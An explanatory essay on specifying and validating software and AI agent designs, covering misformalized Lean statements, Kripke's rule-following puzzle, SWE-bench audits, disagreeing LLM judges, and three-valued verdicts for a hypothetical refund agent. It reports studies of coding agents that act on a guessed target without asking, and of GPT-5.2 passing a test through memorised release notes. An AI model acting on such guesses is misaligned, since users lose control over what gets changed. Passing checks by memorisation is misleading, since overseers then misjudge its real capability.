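Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make formal proofs much cheaper. Proving the correctness of seL4, an operating system core with 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. If AI can write such proofs, the hard part will be defining the specification. Kleppmann considers this progress, because a specification is far quicker to write than a proof. AI could also translate between formal and ordinary language, and Kleppmann thinks the risk of losing subtleties is manageable.

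*Specifications Don't Exist*, an article by the software verification company Galois, argues that most systems have no agreed specification to write down. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and the cores of operating systems are exceptions, because their designers and users broadly agree on what they should do and simple mathematics can express it. For a web browser or a word processor, documents, tests, user stories and people's habits each specify part of the system, and these often contradict one another.

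The article's evidence comes partly from Galois engineers' conversations with clients. When the engineers report that a system doesn't match its documents, a client may answer that the difference doesn't matter or that the team changed that behaviour six months ago. The engineers may also ask whether a new specification should allow some behaviour and find that the client has never considered the situation.

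Galois worked for several years with the organisation that maintains the PDF standard, but the resulting formal specification neither matched what real PDF readers do nor settled what they should do. The format has a public standard and many programs that implement it, which should have made it an easier case. But users tend to blame the program when a file won't open, so each program repairs faulty files in its own way. Engineers could classify some files in a large collection as good and some as bad, but they couldn't classify most of them.

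This is strong evidence that specifying an existing system can be very difficult. It is weaker evidence for the article's larger claim that most systems cannot be specified precisely and coherently, because the evidence comes from only one format and the writer's experience with clients. Kleppmann's optimism applies better to systems like seL4 than to a browser.

The invented shop has parts of both kinds. A payment limit is easy to state once the owners have chosen one, whereas what counts as "reasonable" is as unclear as what counts as a faulty PDF. R1 is easier to settle than the PDF format, because a few owners can decide what it will mean. But if they had never thought about split refunds, they are forming a new intention when they decide, not reporting one they already had. The reviewer should record when they decided, so that nobody later assumes R1 had that meaning all along.

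Galois recommends partial specifications that are useful immediately, such as test cases. The shop could do this by keeping the owners' answers about particular refunds and checking every new version of the rules against them.

### Mathematical statements and their proofs

In mathematics, people can check proofs so reliably that most of the remaining doubt is about the statement being proved. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step. Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past such a checker, though researchers have found at least one flaw in Lean's kernel, which its developers have since fixed. Even a perfect kernel cannot determine whether the formal statement expresses the problem mathematicians wanted to solve.

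*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection, started at Google DeepMind, of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. They include 1,642 open conjectures, 2,923 solved problems and 2,994 supporting statements. Contributors translate most of them from books, papers and websites. When a formal statement doesn't capture the intended one, the maintainers call it a misformalization. They have corrected 291 of these and sorted them into three levels and six types:

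| Level | Type | Typical fault | Corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | A misplaced bracket changes the meaning | 9 | 3.1% |
| Translation | Semantic | The translator overlooks how Lean represents something | 103 | 35.4% |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The translator omits a stated condition or confuses "for every" with "for some" | 140 | 48.1% |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | The source takes a condition for granted | 23 | 7.9% |
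| Source | Reporting | The statement changed as people copied it | 15 | 5.2% |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a mathematical error | 1 | 0.3% |

An error at the translation level occurs when the source is accurate and explicit but the translator gets it wrong. One contributor tried to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd by requiring an odd coefficient for every power of $x$. But Lean treats the coefficient of any power above a polynomial's highest as 0, which is even. In $3x + 5$, for example, the coefficient of $x^2$ is 0. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been trivially true.

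An underspecified source is accurate but omits details that its readers are expected to supply. For instance, a mathematician may ask whether something is true for every $N$ but mean every sufficiently large $N$. In such cases, the author's intended meaning isn't written in the source.

The invented shop's R1 could go wrong at each level. A programmer might translate "above $200" as "$200 or more", an error anyone could correct by rereading R1. R1 leaves open whether the limit covers one refund or a whole order, so the programmer would have to ask. The owners may also have typed $200 when they meant $250, and nothing in R1 would give the programmer a reason to ask about that.

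Translation errors make up 87% of the corrections, but their share of all faults may be lower, because the table counts only faults that someone found and fixed. A person who knows Lean can often spot a translation error by comparing the formal statement with its source, but spotting an error in the source may take an expert in the subject, so more of those may remain uncorrected.

#### How the maintainers catch misformalizations

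Someone who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution to *Formal Conjectures*. Reviewers also use language models to compare the formal statements with their sources. Contributors add small facts that should be provable if the definitions are right, much like the cases that a specification must accept. A test that $3x + 5$ has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition. Such tests, together with basic facts about the definitions, make up 36.4% of the collection.

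The maintainers also run automated provers on the statements to look for both proofs and disproofs. If a prover settles a famous open problem in a few lines, the formal statement probably misstates it. They report that when they inspect the results, they mainly find misformalizations.

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a system that keeps a language model working on a Lean proof until a checker accepts it or the budget runs out. They tried it on 236 targets from the collection that they had selected as open. It settled eight, two of them after the researchers had corrected the statements. It also produced short disproofs that exposed faulty statements, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture about four-dimensional spheres. The formal statement did not rule out spaces in which some pairs of points cannot be separated, and such a space gave an easy counterexample unrelated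 to the real conjecture.

Moalla and colleagues also faced problems in which the solver supplies part of the statement. If a problem asks for the largest possible number of some object, a solver could define the answer as "the largest possible number" and then prove that the two are equal, which would be valid but uninformative. The researchers therefore fixed the answers in advance where they could, and left out problems where fixing the answer would have removed the point of the question. The invented shop would have the same flaw if a rule required the agent to stay within a customer's refund allowance but the agent could set the allowance.

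These methods still miss errors. *Formal Conjectures* released a fixed set of 100 statements, and a later audit by its maintainers found that at least 14 didn't match their sources. Seven differed slightly but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the intended ones. Four were too strict because they were impossible to prove as written, even for someone who had solved the intended problem. The other three were too loose because a solver could prove them without establishing everything the source claimed. The set left out open conjectures, so its error rate may not apply to them.

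### Three Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which a website now catalogues. People have used AI to solve several of them. Three of the cases in *Formal Conjectures* show how a statement can go wrong even when no proof is at fault.

The formal statement of problem 124 contained an extra condition that nobody had intended. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, to prove that statement. The extra condition limited the theorem to the cases that met it, so a proof that relied on the condition would have left the real problem open. Aristotle's proof happened not to use the condition, so it still solved the real problem.

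Problem 978 had too few conditions. It concerns a polynomial $f$ of degree $k$ and asks whether infinitely many whole numbers $n$ make $f(n)$ free of $(k-2)$th powers, meaning that $f(n)$ is not divisible by $p^{k-2}$ for any prime $p$. If some $p^{k-2}$ divides $f(n)$ for every $n$, the answer is trivially no. People noticed the missing conditions when they tried to state the problem in Lean, without needing a proof. The revised wording excludes this case and also requires $k$ to be greater than 3 and not a power of two.

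Problem 728 was harder to repair, because it was unclear what Erdős had meant. It concerns whole numbers for which

$$a!\,b! \text{ divides } n!\,(a+b-n)!$$

and asks how large the gap $a+b-n$ can be. The wording in the source required $a$ and $b$ to exceed a certain fraction of $n$ and the gap to exceed a multiple of $\log n$. Read literally, this has a trivial solution: let $a$, $b$ and $n$ be equal. Both sides are then $n!\,n!$, and the gap is $n$, which is far larger than $\log n$ when $n$ is large.

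According to Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), on 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one version of the problem, but mathematicians on the website's forum couldn't tell whether it was the intended version. They agreed to treat the proof as a partial result, and they agreed on which version should count as the problem. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to that version, and by 6 January Aristotle had proved it.

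The final theorem keeps the gap between two chosen multiples of $\log n$ and $a$ and $b$ below $n$ by a fixed fraction, so it excludes the trivial solution. Lean could confirm both of Aristotle's proofs, but it could not determine which one answered Erdős's question. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody could ask him. The forum's decision is a sensible reconstruction, but it may not be exactly what he meant.

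### Statements fixed before anyone had a proof

Settling a statement before anyone has a proof can make the eventual proof much more convincing. In 2026, mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. They also announced a solution to the Hopf problem, which asks whether a six-dimensional sphere can have a complex structure. *Formal Conjectures* already contained statements of both problems, and formal proofs against those statements confirmed the results.

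OpenAI also used a statement from the collection when it announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI's Lean file changes only technical details of the statement, such as notation and imported libraries. Readers can compare the two files and see that OpenAI didn't write its own version of the problem to suit its proof. The kernel checks the proof itself separately.

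People who write a formal statement after finding a proof may unintentionally choose the version that their proof fits. Publishing the statement before anyone has a proof prevents this. It also gives experts time to read the statement and automated provers time to look for trivial solutions. The statement can still be wrong, as the audit of the 100 statements showed.

The owners of the invented shop can take the same precaution by writing down, before anyone builds the workflow, whether the agent may pay five refunds of $190, a further $5 for postage, or $150 for a $40 kettle. If they wait until the agent is running and then learn that it pays $250 without approval, they may persuade themselves that they had intended that limit.

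## Why the designers' meaning needs human judgement

If the owners of the invented shop say that they meant R1 to cover a whole order, their answer normally settles the matter. If they say that their workflow never pays more than $200 without approval, they may be wrong, and a program that searches the workflow is more likely to find the mistake. People use the phrase "human judgement" both for the claim that designers have authority over what they meant and for the claim that people judge designs more accurately than programs do. Designers do have that authority, within limits, but how accurately people judge designs depends heavily on the question.

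### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke drew a puzzle about rules from the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets it out with an example from arithmetic. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone now asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic objects that the correct answer is 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, called quus:

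$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum a person has ever done fits quus as well as plus. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, quotes Kripke's explanation that he had given himself "only a finite number of examples".

The sceptic asks what fact about the woman made "plus" mean addition. The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and that she may recall all her past calculations perfectly. She could cite the instructions she learned at school, but their words have deviant interpretations too. She could cite her disposition to give the sum whenever someone asks, but some numbers are too large for her to have any disposition to add them, and another function like quus could differ from addition only for those numbers. After rejecting several more candidates, the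 sceptic concludes that no fact about her made "plus" mean addition.

Kripke found this conclusion intolerable. His solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, was that a community may say she means addition if her answers agree with everyone else's in enough cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes philosophers who reject the puzzle instead. Some hold that facts about meaning exist but nobody can explain them in simpler terms. John McDowell argues that the sceptic wrongly assumes people must always interpret an expression to understand it.

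A reviewer doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the practical lesson depends only on the sceptic's starting point, that a finite set of examples fits more than one rule. If $m$ yes-or-no cases remain untested, $2^m$ different rules agree on everything tested so far. Ten untested cases leave 1,024 rules. Most would be as silly as quus, but some would be sensible. Suppose the owners of the invented shop mark 50 past refunds as right or wrong, and no customer appears twice. A rule that limits each refund to $200 and a rule that limits each customer's total to $200 would give the same verdict on all 50.

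### Whether a model can infer the intended rule

Nobody would seriously choose quus, and a capable language model would reject it. Perhaps the model could also identify the intended rule in realistic cases, so that nobody would have to ask the designers.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Lewis thought that adding was a more natural thing to intend than "quadding", which needs a separate clause for large numbers. When someone's past behaviour fits both, he argued, she means the more natural one. This argument works well against quadding but less well for R1, because limits on each refund, each order and each customer are all natural, and a shop could reasonably adopt any of them.

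Lewis's proposal also doesn't explain why people normally take a speaker's word for what she means. She doesn't discover her meaning by looking for the simplest rule that fits her past behaviour, and it is hard to see why others should trust her word if her meaning depended only on which rule was most natural.

According to Hossein Khani, in *Intention, Judgement-Dependence and Self-Deception*, Crispin Wright holds that a person's best judgement about what she intends makes it true that she intends it. A judgement counts as best if she has the concepts it requires, attends to the question and is not deceiving herself. Others should presume that she isn't deceiving herself unless they have evidence that she is. Hossein Khani thinks the condition about self-deception is unnecessary, but keeps the rest.

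If Wright is correct, a model can at most predict the judgement that settles the matter. *Intention and Judgment-Dependence*, by Hossein Khani, describes the opposing view that an interpreter's judgements, not the person's own, capture what she has in mind. Several philosophers have discussed whether Donald Davidson held this view. The view is probably the best philosophical support for letting a model infer the rule, since a model could in principle be a very good interpreter. But the model would still need something to interpret, and owners who have never mentioned split refunds have given it very little.

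People can also be wrong about their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives the example of Kate, who trusts her mother but believes her therapist when he tells her that she doesn't. Being asked about an attitude can also create it. Someone who has never considered whether there will be a third world war may form a belief when asked and report it as if they had always held it. Similarly, an owner asked what R1 meant may decide on a meaning then and report it as the original one.

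The owners have authority over R1 partly because they know their own minds and partly because they are entitled to decide how their shop pays refunds. Even an owner who has forgotten what she meant last year can decide what the rule will be from now on, and a model that predicts her decision hasn't made it for her.

So inference gives evidence of an intention, sometimes strong evidence. Suppose a model searches the invented shop's old emails and finds one in which an owner wrote that nobody should receive more than $200 without one of the owners knowing. This suggests that the limit applies to each customer's total. If the owner now says that the limit applied to each refund, the reviewer should show her the email. She might realise she had misremembered, or say she has changed her mind. The model's search would have helped in either case, but the shop would not have a settled rule until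 she answered.

#### Agents that guess

Experiments suggest that agents can infer what a user means when the context leaves only one candidate. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on incomplete instructions for managing software systems. Agents coped with vague wording when it could refer to only one thing. When the instruction left the target open, those that acted tended to pick a plausible object from the surrounding files and change it without checking which one the user meant. The damage a mistake could do made almost no difference to this, with agents refusing in 0.5% of runs when the potential damage was lower and 1.0% when it was higher.

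*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate would have risen by about 15 percentage points if they had received the goal information missing from their instructions. Information about constraints mattered less for finishing the task, but it would have raised compliance with the constraints by 4.5 points. These estimates are for particular agents, and better ones may guess more successfully. That would reduce mistakes, but the user would still be the one who knew, or had to decide, which target was right.

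### Designers who disagree or never decided

Sometimes the designers had no settled meaning for the reviewer to find. In *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, Abbaschian (2026) treats an unsettled intention and an ambiguous wording as separate sources of misunderstanding. Both can produce the same text. The rule "A refund above $200 needs a person's approval" might come from an owner who meant the limit to apply to each customer's total refunds but worded it badly, or from one who never considered that a customer might request several.

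The difference matters to a reviewer because the remedies differ. An owner with a settled intention can correct the wording. If two owners had settled but different intentions, both can report them truthfully and the shop still has no common meaning for R1. If nobody considered the question, there is no intention to report. In the last two cases, somebody has to make a decision before validation has anything to compare the specification with. A reviewer who instead picks the most likely reading and passes the design has verified it against the reviewer's own rule.

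Automated tools can hide the ambiguity in an instruction. Abbaschian imagines a head of state who asks an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry without saying whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out. The assistant chooses the more serious reading and doesn't mention the other. The ministry's own assistant treats the letter as an order, and the minister, who reads only a summary, takes its lack of hedging as a sign of urgency. None of these steps is unusual, but nobody has an opportunity to ask what the head of state meant.

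People often catch such problems in ordinary conversation. Abbaschian cites one study in which speakers stopped to clear up a difficulty about once every 1.4 minutes, and another in which people did this less when they knew they were addressing an artificial agent. An agent's designers may therefore get fewer questions about their instructions than they would from a new employee, and may conclude that the instructions are clear.

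### How accurately people judge code

Experiments can test whether people judge more accurately than programs. The best evidence comes from software, because automated tests and human reviewers can judge the same work.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, an AI system receives a description and the code as it stood before anyone fixed it, then writes a patch, a proposed change to the code. The patch passes if it satisfies tests that the system never sees.

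In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a study in which four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 such patches by five language models. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They didn't know who or what had written each patch, and METR asked them to review it as they normally would, but not to object if it lacked its own tests.

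METR also gave them 47 patches that people had written and that the projects had in fact merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of that figure:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of AI patches accepted}}{0.68}$$

The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests. On average, their acceptance rates were 34.9 percentage points below the automated test scores. After an adjustment that would raise a 34% acceptance rate to 50%, the average gap was 24.2 points.

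Some patches passed the tests even though they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Maintainers rejected others for their quality, for instance because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. These rejections aren't evidence that the tests were inaccurate, since the tests never covered style. Maintainers also have largely the final say on how tidy the code must be, whereas whether a patch breaks other code is a matter of fact.

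Maintainers approved only 68% of the 47 human patches, although maintainers of the same projects had once accepted all of them. Either the standards had changed, or decisions varied between reviewers or from one day to the next. The disagreement was often narrow, and on average the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptable. METR's adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches about as often as good human ones, which the study didn't test.

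METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

#### Tests that reject correct solutions

METR's study mostly shows tests passing work that people would reject. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the opposite fault in the same benchmark, with tests failing work that people would accept. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions for 59.4% of these problems.

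In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One problem was to make a tool called pyreverse read type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a piece of code expects. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gave its function another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. One set checked fixes for three faults in a mathematical function, although the description mentioned only one. Both kinds of test are too strict because they reject solutions that do everything in the description.

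A model may pass an overly strict test for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 was given a problem whose tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that was not mentioned in the problem. In its written reasoning, the model referred to release notes that included the parameter, which it had evidently seen in training. OpenAI concluded that scores on the benchmark increasingly reflected what models had seen in training, and stopped reporting them.

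OpenAI had already tried to remove these faults when it compiled the benchmark in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. The later audit found flaws in about 82 of the 138 problems it examined, which is 16.4% of all 500 even if the other 362 have no flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid patch. These findings differ partly because OpenAI deliberately audited problems that a strong model kept failing. But expert reviewers evidently disagree about tests as well as about patches.

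OpenAI had recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed every one.

| Reviewers | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 | Share whose main fault was tests that checked too little |
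|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents, with a researcher's final decision | 200 | 27.4% | 4.1% |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% | 9.4% |

The last column covers tests that are too loose to reject an incomplete fix. The engineers reported this fault more than twice as often as the other group. We cannot tell from these figures alone whether they were more perceptive or stricter, and neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter left out. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Its own models compete on both benchmarks, so an independent audit would be useful.

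These studies are good evidence that automated tests can be both too strict and too loose, but weak evidence that people are generally more accurate. Experts missed many of the faults in 2024, and maintainers rejected nearly a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. A person is still the better choice for deciding whether a patch suits a project, while a program is better for comparing 10,000 refund amounts with $200.

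### Three models and one specification

Language models could perhaps interpret a specification in place of people. If several capable models interpret it the same way, one might conclude that its meaning is clear enough for any of them to apply it.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested this on the document in which OpenAI describes how its language models should behave. Starting from a list of 3,307 values, such as responsible creativity and business optimisation, they had models write more than 300,000 requests in which two of these values conflict. Twelve models answered the requests. Three of them (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged whether the answers from OpenAI's models complied with the document, so o3 judged some of its own answers. Each judge received the whole document, the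 request and the answer, and labelled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

Claude flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, while o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. They agreed with one another as follows:

| Pair of judges | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |

Pairs of judges agreed 72.3% of the time on average, but they would have agreed 52% of the time if they had flagged answers at random at the three judges' average rate of 40%. Fleiss's kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges, was only 0.42.

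Most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined came from different readings of the requirements rather than from carelessness. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 judged this compliant because the curriculum contained no false statements, while Claude judged that leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. In another case, o3 was the stricter judge. A model had used an invented example to explain how a bank might assess loans. Claude accepted the response as educational, but o3 faulted it for giving financial advice without a disclaimer.

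Zhang and colleagues find such disagreements useful because they show a specification's writers where it needs a definition, an example or an explicit exception. Disagreements among the answering models were similarly useful. All five of OpenAI's models broke the document's rules in 9.7% of the requests on which their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% of those on which they differed least. But the requests were deliberately difficult, and the same three judges decided what counted as breaking a rule, so these figures don't estimate how often the document is unclear in everyday use. All the models are also at least a year old.

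Newer judges may agree more, but agreement doesn't prove that they have understood a specification's purpose. One part of OpenAI's document requires the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, to avoid advice that could injure someone if it is wrong, and to give a disclaimer and only general guidance. In *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), judges marked several models' answers as non-compliant with this part because they explained how to perform CPR.

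Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges followed the text's literal wording rather than its intent. They are very probably right, since it is hard to believe that OpenAI wanted its models to withhold CPR instructions in an emergency. But their conclusion is also an inference about what OpenAI meant. OpenAI could confirm the inference and reword the passage, or explain that it had worried about people injuring someone by following bad instructions.

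### A procedure for asking the designers

A reviewer who has found two or more plausible readings can put the question to the designers in five steps:

1. Write down cases on which the readings give different answers, as TiCoder did for programs.
2. Have each person who is responsible for the rule answer alone and in writing, with "undecided" as a permitted answer.
3. Compare the answers. If they differ, have the designers discuss their reasons, and then have the person with authority over the rule decide.
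4. Record the decision, its date, who made it, and whether it reports an earlier intention or creates a new one.
5. Amend the specification and rerun all the earlier cases on the new wording.

The designers should answer separately, because a discussion could hide that they never agreed. OpenAI used a similar procedure in its audit of SWE-bench Pro. Each engineer judged a task from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the automated analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review. If a model has already guessed what the designers meant, the reviewer should not show them the guess until they have answered.

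A short list of cases is better than a long one. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that asking more clarifying questions about software tasks often failed to improve the results or made them worse, partly because the additional questions introduced irrelevant or unusable information. The users in that experiment were simulated, but real owners are even less likely to welcome a 60-item questionnaire. The questions also have to be ones the owner can answer. She can say whether a particular customer should have to wait for approval, but she may not know whether R1 "aggregates over accounts".

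Wright's conditions also suggest that the reviewer should make sure the owners understand the terms in a case, give them time to think, and show them any evidence that conflicts with their answers.

#### The limit in R1

In the invented shop, the reviewer wants to know whether R1 limits each refund or each customer's total. The two owners, Dana and Luis, separately consider two cases in which nobody approved anything:

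| Case | If R1 limits each refund | If R1 limits each customer's total | Dana | Luis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer receives $150 on each of two orders in one week | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| A customer receives $150 in January and $150 in November | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Luis's answers fit a limit on each refund, but Dana's fit neither reading. She objects to the two refunds in one week but not to the same amounts ten months apart, so she must have in mind a total over some shorter period. The reviewer hadn't thought of this reading and would have missed it with only the first case.

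When they compare answers, Dana explains that she worried about customers splitting a large claim, as in the $950 example. Luis had wanted to spare the staff from approving small payments, and splitting had never occurred to him. Until now the shop had no common intention on this point, so neither owner is correcting the other. They agree that Dana should decide because she is responsible for the shop's money, and she chooses a period of 30 days. If $S_i$ is the amount of payment $i$ plus everything the same customer received in the 30 days before it, the new R1 is

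$$S_i > 200 \Rightarrow \text{a person approved payment } i \text{ beforehand}.$$

According to the record, Dana made this decision on 7 October, Luis had previously understood the limit as applying to each refund, and the 30-day period is new. If the agent paid one customer two refunds of $150 in September, the reviewer shouldn't report a violation, because the owners didn't adopt the rule until October.

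The amendment also means that a program can no longer determine whether a refund needs approval just by comparing one amount with $200. It also needs the payment provider's record of what the customer has recently received. When the reviewer reruns the earlier cases, the $5 postage refund that followed an approved $250 refund once again needs its own approval. Dana can accept that or write an exception.

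A new term such as "customer" raises new questions. A person with two accounts might count as one customer or two, and so might a couple who share an account. The reviewer could invent such cases forever, as Kripke's sceptic would. It is more sensible to ask about those that are likely or would be expensive to get wrong, list the others as undecided, and go back to the owners if one of them arises.

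### Who may say whether the design is good

Dana's decision settles what R1 means, but she has no special authority on whether R1 is a good rule, and other people may know more about that. The staff who approve refunds know whether they have time to read the complaints or just click "approve". Customers know how long they wait and whether anyone explains the delay. An accountant may have seen how people split claims in other shops. Similarly, METR chose maintainers as reviewers because they would have had to look after the code they accepted.

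These people can also be wrong, and they may want incompatible things. A customer would like every refund paid immediately, while an accountant might want all of them approved first. They also have different powers, since the owners can keep the rule over a customer's objection but not against a court's ruling. None of these people can tell Dana what she meant by R1, and she can't answer their objections by saying she meant it. If the law required the shop to pay refunds within 14 days and approvals regularly took three weeks, the shop would be breaking the law even if its agent followed R1 perfectly.

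## Rules for giving or withholding a verdict

Once the checks have run and the owners have answered, the reviewer has to write a report, and some questions will still be open. The report gives each property one of three verdicts:

- **Pass.** The reviewer has evidence that the property holds in every case it covers, under assumptions that the report states. A pass from a sound checker is enough, and so is an inspection of every case if there are only a few.
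- **Failure.** The reviewer has a counterexample, such as a path through the workflow that breaks the rule, and has confirmed that it is real.
- **Undetermined.** The reviewer has neither.

Establishing a failure takes much less evidence than establishing a pass. In the invented shop, one unapproved payment of $500 is enough to fail R1, but a thousand properly approved payments don't establish that the next one will be approved. If a checker reports nothing, that doesn't establish either verdict.

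When assessing a property requires judgement, the evidence is the recorded decision of a person the owners have authorised to make that judgement. An LLM judge can provide an estimate, which needs separate rules.

### Reasons for abstaining

"Undetermined" is not much use to the owners unless they know why the reviewer abstained, because each reason calls for a different next step:

| Reason | Example from the invented shop | What could settle it |
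|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Nobody kept the approval records for March | Finding the records, or other evidence of the same fact |
| Exhausted resources | The checker runs out of memory | More memory, or a simpler description of the workflow |
| Ambiguous wording | "Customer" could mean an account or a person | The author of the rule explains and rewords it |
| A question of judgement | Whether a complaint is "reasonable" | An authorised person judges it |
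| An intention not yet decided | Nobody has considered whether two people who share an account have one limit or two | The owner decides |

A faster computer may help with the second reason but not the others. If several reasons apply to one property, the report should list them all. Otherwise the owners may spend a week recovering old records and then learn that the rule was also ambiguous.

When wording is ambiguous, as with the shop's conflicting limits of $200 and $250, the reviewer can still give a verdict on any case where all plausible readings agree. A case is undetermined only if the readings differ on it.

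### Combining the results

A design has to satisfy all its rules, so the reviewer combines their verdicts as follows:

1. If any property fails, the design fails.
2. If every property passes, the design passes.
3. In all other cases, the verdict is undetermined.

If we rank failure below undetermined and undetermined below pass, the combined verdict is simply the lowest of the separate ones:

$$v = \min(v_1, v_2, \dots, v_n)$$

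Verdicts on separate properties combine like "and" in Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic. A design that fails on one property fails overall, even if other properties are undecided, because no answer to the open questions could change the result. It passes overall only if it passes on every property.

The reviewer should apply the rule to whole properties, not to the predicates inside them. R1 requires approval only above a limit. If a customer's only refund is $150 and the approval record is missing, the predicate "an approval exists" is false or unknown, but the refund complies because R1 doesn't require approval for it. A reviewer who treated each predicate as a separate requirement would raise a false alarm.

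The rule also passes a design that has no listed properties, because none can fail. So the combined verdict means little unless the report lists the properties beside it, along with any the reviewer left out.

#### "No failures found"

Many reports summarise their results with a count of failures or a percentage. Here are four invented reports on 20 properties:

| Passes | Failures | Undetermined | Passes as a share of all 20 | Passes as a share of those decided | Combined verdict |
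|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | Pass |
| 17 | 0 | 3 | 85% | 100% | Undetermined |
| 17 | 3 | 0 | 85% | 85% | Failure |
| 1 | 0 | 19 | 5% | 100% | Undetermined |

"No failures found" is true of the first, second and fourth reports, although the fourth reviewer settled only one property. The second and third reports both score 85%, but the second has three undetermined properties and the third has three failures. Leaving out undetermined properties makes the score more misleading, because the fourth report then scores 100% for that one property.

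These reports differ in coverage, the share of properties that received a pass or a failure: 85% in the second, 100% in the third and 5% in the fourth. Even when reported with coverage, a percentage gives every property equal weight, so a design could offset a failure for making an unapproved payment by passing several checks on how its messages look.

### Solvers and monitors

Some of the tools behind these checks already have a third answer. An SMT solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. To check R1, the reviewer describes the workflow to the solver and asks for a payment that breaks the rule. There are three possible answers:

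- `sat` means that such a payment exists, and the solver can supply its details as a counterexample.
- `unsat` means that no such payment exists in the workflow as described.
- `unknown` means that the solver has established neither.

When a solver returns "unknown", a user can ask why. The solver may have run out of memory, or its method may not cover conditions of that kind. Some of these results are unavoidable, because mathematicians have proved that for equations that multiply whole-number variables together, no procedure can determine in every case whether a solution exists.

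A careless programmer can mishandle the third answer, `unknown`, in one line of code. If the shop's code reports a failure on `sat` and a pass on anything else, every `unknown` becomes a false pass.

Monitoring an agent while it runs raises a different problem, because the run isn't over. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart developed a three-valued logic for this. If $u$ is the record of everything that has happened so far and $\varphi$ is the property, the monitor's verdict is

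$$[u \models \varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if every possible continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ \text{false} & \text{if no possible continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ \text{inconclusive} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The verdict on R1 stays inconclusive until a payment breaks the rule, then becomes permanently false. It cannot become true while the agent may still make another payment, so only a check of the design can establish that R1 holds.

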